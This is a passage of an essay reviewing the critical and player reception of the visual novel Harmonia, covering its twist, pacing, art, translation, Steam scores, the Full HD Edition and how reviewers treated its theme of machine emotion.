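The twist is probably a bigger cause. To hide that the townspeople are Phiroids, the writers have to hide most of their pasts, so the reader sees the same three moods for hours but learns very little about the characters who have them. Tipi's wait for her parents is perhaps the saddest thing in the story, but the writers can't reveal how long she has waited without giving the twist away.

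### The twist and the pacing

Most reviewers avoid spoilers, so it is often unclear which twist they mean. Operation Rainfall's reviewer called one twist "semi-predictable" without identifying it. Game Ramble's reviewer thought some twists were obvious and others changed too little to matter. *Harmonia (PC)* describes the twist as easy to predict, though it calls the story confusing for a while as one mystery followed another.

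Players were divided too. Wasdland's *Harmonia on Steam* reprints a few of their reviews. In February 2026, one player wrote that they "almost had it all figured out" but were still slightly surprised. Another wrote in April 2025 that the story made less sense the more it twisted, and that they would have preferred a comfortable tale of everyday life after the apocalypse.

That second complaint is close to TechRaptor's, whose reviewer found the reveal nonsensical. But readers who guessed the twist must have found some sense in the clues. Some may have guessed only half of it, since the fixed moods hint at the truth about the townspeople but not about Rei. *Harmonia (PC)* describes seeing the twist coming and still finding the ending sad.

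Reviewers agree more about the story's pacing, which is slow for hours and then hurried. Palas found the last chapters entertaining but shallow, because the answers raised new puzzles that the story never solved. DualShockers' reviewer preferred the second half and thought the conclusion strong, and Operation Rainfall's reviewer thought the later chapters tied up the plot nicely. Game Ramble's reviewer said the game instead races through its introductions and then slows down, and found the ending rushed but the epilogue much more uplifting than expected.

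The player on RAWG points out that the first chapters are much longer than the later ones. This probably makes the problem worse, since the chapters where the least happens take the longest to read. These chapters have a purpose on a second reading, when readers can recognize Madd's temper and Tipi's tears as clues, but a critic reviewing a new release will usually read it only once.

### Art, music and translation

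Even the harshest critic, TechRaptor's reviewer, liked the art and music, listing them as the game's only two strengths. Estrada thought the character drawings brought out the frailty of the people and their world. Operation Rainfall's reviewer liked small details, such as the pattern on Tipi's bear, but noticed that the early chapters reuse illustrations, particularly those of Shiona.

The male characters got less praise. Game Ramble's reviewer found Rei and Madd generic beside Shiona and Tipi, and the player on RAWG also disliked Madd's design. Palas thought a sandstorm effect over the backgrounds was not enough to suggest the end of the world. He did not blame the artists, because the story seldom makes Rei deal with the devastation.

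Two reviewers disagreed about Active Gaming Media's English translation. Operation Rainfall's reviewer said it flowed well and had very few errors, while Hardcore Gamer's Estrada found it "slightly off" and less poetic than the Japanese was probably meant to be.

Both reviewers could be right, since a translation can be correct and still lose the poetry. Neither could compare it with the Japanese text, which Key had not yet released. The player on RAWG, who speaks English, Japanese and Spanish, could compare the English with the recorded voices. They agreed that some things were lost, which supports Estrada a little, though they said hearing the actors helped. Losing the poetry matters more here than a few spelling mistakes would, because a girl in the story describes feelings as colours and shapes.

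### The comparison with *Planetarian*

Reviewers often compare *Harmonia* with *Planetarian*, usually unfavorably. TechRaptor's reviewer described *Planetarian* as a story of hope in a dying world but wrote that *Harmonia* "meanders". Game Ramble's reviewer liked both but found *Harmonia* less emotional. A player on Wasdland wrote in December 2025 that the two felt similar but *Planetarian* was definitely stronger.

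The player on RAWG rejects the comparison with *Planetarian* because *Harmonia* has a larger cast and puts its protagonist in a very different position. That is a fair point about the plots, but Visual Arts invited the comparison by introducing *Harmonia* on Steam as the latest kinetic novel from the studio that made *Planetarian*. Operation Rainfall's reviewer called *Planetarian* the prequel, though the stories are separate.

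*Planetarian* also has an easier task, because its readers know from the start who is human and who is a robot, and can begin to care about the robot as a robot. Readers of *Harmonia* find out what Shiona is only when she has little time left.

### Why players' scores look so much higher

The share of positive Steam reviews for the original version has stayed at about 95%. Steam showed 95% of 679 reviews as positive in November 2024, Wasdland counted 707 of 741 in March 2026, and Vaporlens' *Harmonia Review Summary* gave 758 of 793 (95.6%) on 3 September 2026. The number of reviews may have grown less than these figures suggest, because the last two counts come from outside trackers. Vaporlens, for example, includes reviews from people who activated the game with a key, which Steam normally leaves out of its main score.

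Steam reviewers can only say whether they recommend a game. Someone who would give *Harmonia* 6 out of 10 may well recommend it, and if every reviewer did the same, the game would score 100%. Game Brain quotes a player of the Full HD Edition who called the story "mid" but recommended the game because they appreciated the remake.

Most Steam reviewers also chose and paid for the game. People who dislike slow Japanese visual novels rarely buy one, and those who buy *Harmonia* often know Key already. Critics have to review games they might never have bought, and both TechRaptor and Operation Rainfall received free copies from the publisher. The price of about $10 probably makes players more forgiving too, though some still advise waiting for a sale.

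High percentages are therefore common for this kind of game, and it is more useful to compare *Harmonia* with its neighbours. Nodal gives these figures for Key's games on Steam:

| Game | Positive reviews | Number of reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Summer Pockets* | 99% | 4,789 |
| *Planetarian HD* | 99% | 3,260 |
| *Clannad* | 98% | 10,460 |
| *Stella of The End* | 97% | 2,926 |
| *Harmonia Full HD Edition* | 96% | 76 |
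| *Harmonia* | 95% | 777 |
| *Tomoyo After* | 91% | 705 |
| *Clannad Side Stories* | 88% | 397 |

On this list, *Harmonia* is one of Key's less popular games, ahead of two *Clannad* spin-offs. Players and critics therefore disagree much less than the gap between 95% and 60 out of 100 suggests. Both groups mostly think it is a decent minor work by a studio that has done better.

### Opinions of the Full HD Edition

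The 2024 edition has far fewer reviews. In November 2024 it had 21 on Steam, 95% of them positive, and in May 2026 its rating there was "Very Positive", based on 57 reviews.

The later version's full voice acting and boxed text addressed two complaints from 2016. Operation Rainfall's reviewer wanted more characters voiced, including Rei, and TechRaptor's reviewer thought the page-like text made the game look unfinished.

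According to Vaporlens' *Info about Harmonia Full HD Edition*, many players praised the new full voice acting, but some disliked Rei's performance, and one called it the worst they had heard in a voiced game. Others missed the old layout and complained that they could not switch back to it.

The most interesting complaint, reported by Vaporlens, is that the new edition loses the drawings' pencil-like shading and the storybook look that went with it. The player on RAWG had admired the small black strokes that created this effect on the original characters. A player quoted by Game Brain also liked it but "didn't fully notice it until a second reading", and welcomed the new edition's download, which is nearly four times smaller. Despite its lower resolution, the older edition may be better for someone who mainly wants Hinoue's last drawings for Key.

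Vaporlens' summaries are automated, so they are a better guide to what players discuss than to how many hold each opinion. They can also be wrong. The summary for the original game refers to Hinoue's "retirement", but she had left Key to work freelance.

### Japan and the game's wider influence

In Japan, *Harmonia* ranked twentieth in PC game sales for May 2017, even though it had only six days to sell that month after its general release. Sales are the only real evidence of how the game did there, and they don't show what Japanese readers thought of it.

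On Nintendo's shop page, Prototype calls the story "well-received the world over". This fairly describes the players' reviews on Steam but overstates how well critics received it.

Vaporlens estimates that the original version has sold 58,859 copies on Steam and earned $588,001. The revenue figure is the number of copies multiplied by the full price of $9.99, so it doesn't account for discounts and is probably too high. The number of copies is also uncertain, because trackers usually estimate sales from the number of reviews. Some fans were devoted enough to translate the game into Russian, Turkish, Spanish and Chinese.

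### How much reviewers wrote about machine emotion

Most reviewers mention emotion as the theme and quickly move on to the pacing or the art. TechRaptor's reviewer never mentions that Rei lacks feelings. Operation Rainfall's reviewer says the game explores its themes well, but doesn't explain what it conveys about them. *Harmonia (PC)* goes a little further and describes Rei as slowly discovering his own humanity, which is literally true because he turns out to be human.

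Palas, who has the most to say, treats the game as a story about the nature of emotion and is interested in how affection from an "orange" person differs from affection from a "blue" one. He also notices how many layers can lie between what people feel and what they show. But he discusses these as questions of character and does not ask whether a machine could really have these feelings.

Reviewers probably say little about machine emotion mainly to avoid spoilers. Before the reveal, Rei seems to be the machine, and the question is whether he can learn to feel. Afterwards, the question is whether Shiona, Tipi and Madd felt anything all along, which a reviewer can't discuss without giving away the plot. According to Vaporlens, players have compared *Harmonia* with *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*, two films about artificial people, and with *Detroit: Become Human*, a later game about androids.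 These comparisons show that some players thought about the subject, but not what they concluded.

There appears to be no scholarship on *Harmonia*, and no sign that AI researchers have discussed it. Its influence seems limited to Key's own audience. *Stella of The End* is weak evidence that *Harmonia* influenced Key's later work, since *Planetarian* came before both.
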